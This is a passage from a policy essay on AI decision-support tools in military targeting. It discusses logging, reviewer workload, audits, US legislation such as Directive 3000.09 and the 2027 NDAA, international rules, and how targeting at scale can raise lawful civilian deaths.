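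The log takes the least effort of these because software can keep it automatically. If each nomination takes up 5 megabytes, 5,000 a day amount to about 9 terabytes a year, which is modest given that one drone can produce many terabytes in a day. Logging the model version matters because several models can work inside the same system. Just Security cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's workflows during the Iran war, in which Maven also used Claude. Testers can rerun a case with the input and the version, but they also need the original output because a language model may produce a different one the second time.

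A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also classes code written by AI as unverified input until someone has reviewed it. Weaker requirements for target nominations would be hard to justify.

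Showing when each database entry was last edited and when the site was last examined might have helped more at Minab than any explanation of a neural network. An entry marked "edited 2025, site last examined 2013" gives a hurried reviewer a reason to ask for a new picture. For this to work, the second date must change only when someone looks at the site.

Written reasons are easy to fake. "Consistent with available intelligence" fits any target, and a reviewer under pressure will paste it into every folder. "Drone pass at 14.10 showed men unloading fish" is more useful because an auditor can look up the flight. The form should therefore ask what the reviewer consulted beyond the material the system supplied, and accept "nothing" as an answer. A commander could learn a good deal about her unit from honest answers of "nothing". At two minutes each, writing reasons for 1,000 nominations would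 take about 33 of the 160 hours that 20 reviewers have between them, while 80 nominations would take less than three.

The best argument for limiting the number of nominations is that a limit makes someone responsible for the pace. If 20 reviewers can properly check 80 nominations a day, a senior officer should have to sign for the eighty-first and give a reason, such as an imminent attack. The reason may well be good, but an inquiry into a mistaken strike on a warehouse would then have a written record of the officer's decision to exceed the limit and of how many checks it displaced.

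Minimum checks should be strictest for targets where a mistake is likely or would kill many people: homes, named individuals, places where crowds gather, and sites that nobody has examined for years. A sensible minimum is two sources with different origins, which requires recording where each source came from. A force can quietly lower a minimum in wartime, as the Israeli army reportedly did for Lavender, so the record should also show who lowered it and when.

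Much of the material in target files would have to stay secret from the public during a war, since publishing it might get an informant killed, but auditors with security clearances should still see it. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, asks for documentation by operators, commanders and legal advisers in a form that supports independent review, "not just internal record keeping". The auditors should choose which files to review, since a unit that picks its own will pick tidy ones. They should report to someone outside the chain of command that ordered the strikes.

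Unlike secret audits, published investigations let families, allies and other armed forces learn what went wrong. Most of what they need is not very sensitive. The Pentagon could say how old the Minab entry was and which checks staff skipped without revealing how it collects intelligence. Officials have an incentive to call embarrassing facts a security risk, so the law should set a deadline for publication and let an outsider decide what to remove.

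### What governments currently require

The main US policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, but it still does not cover software that only recommends targets. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that nobody has clearly defined "appropriate". A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called the same undefined word a loophole when it appeared in a Senate bill.

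President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had told a Senate hearing in May that the rules "absolutely" needed updating, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were mine-hunting and missile defence, so he may not have been thinking about reviewers and their workloads.

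The House version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would extend the Pentagon's policy to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agreed that Congress should oversee such systems, but worried that it might not loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved. The House text also calls for a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but leaves most of the details to the Pentagon.

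The Senate committee's version is more specific. Its Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force. The Pentagon would have to test systems in realistic conditions, update its legal reviews, keep a repository of failures and near misses, and record "target selection data and logic". Nobody can write down the logic of a large neural network in a form a person could follow, so the data is the useful part of that last requirement. The bill would also give testing duties to the Pentagon's operational test office. Liang reports that the department wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

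Just Security notes that none of the bills deals with pace. A force could satisfy the Senate's requirements with a clear chain of command and a trained operator who has a stop button and 300 nominations to get through in a morning. Senator Elissa Slotkin's separate bill has a test that would be worth borrowing for decision support. The bill would let the defence secretary waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing the same job, so someone would have to measure both rates.

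These provisions were not yet law in mid-November. The full House had passed its version by 15 October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, and called the outlook uncertain. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate section draws, as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. The ideas could therefore return if this year's bill fails or drops them.

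The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The list includes nobody from the Pentagon or its suppliers, which have the figures that could confirm or refute this warning. A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had told defence officials in a letter that the rush to adopt AI might have led to faulty operations.

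International rules are looser still. The United States launched a Political Declaration on the military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for legal reviews, auditable methods and training against automation bias, and it is broad enough to include decision support. It is not binding and has no inspectors. In Geneva, experts from states in the UN's conventional weapons treaty have debated autonomous weapons for about a decade. Their latest mandate was to draw up elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in late 2026. They work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Marijan sees broad agreement that existing law applies and that humans must remain responsible, but thinks states find it easier to affirm these principles than to apply them. Because the Geneva mandate is about autonomous weapons, even a successful treaty might not cover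 a program that gives an analyst a list of names.

### More attacks, each of them lawful

All these rules aim to prevent unlawful or mistaken attacks. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany are more worried about what happens if the software identifies targets correctly. The law of war does not require armed forces to attack every lawful target. They have held back for moral or practical reasons, and often because they lacked the staff to find more targets. Software removes that staffing limit, so armed forces can come closer to causing as much destruction as the law allows.

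Shereshevsky compares a human team that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each attack is expected to kill one civilian, and the military advantage is large enough to make this lawful, attacking every target would kill 100 civilians a year with the human team and 18,250 with the system. Proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, would not ordinarily prevent the higher toll, because commanders apply it to one attack at a time.

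The two scholars suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision-support software. Under one rule, such a strike would be presumed illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its fighters among civilians.

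In testimony from Gaza, officers described limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths as something they could use up, and a legal threshold could also become a number to aim for. The restriction to high-value targets looks more promising. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army had followed something like it before the war, when it reserved attacks on homes for senior militants. Either rule would also need a better trigger than the use of software, because a commander could avoid the rule by having an analyst retype the list. The stricter standard would be harder to evade if it applied to any campaign above a certain number of strikes a day, and it would then cover a force that reached the same pace without software.

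Shereshevsky says his argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies without such software would destroy less. A faster campaign might also end a war sooner and save lives on balance. Tal Mimran's remark that human teams run out of good targets fits the idea that a shortage of targets used to restrain armies. But he also said those teams then turn to weaker intelligence. If so, the slower army would keep bombing, and more of its targets would be wrong.
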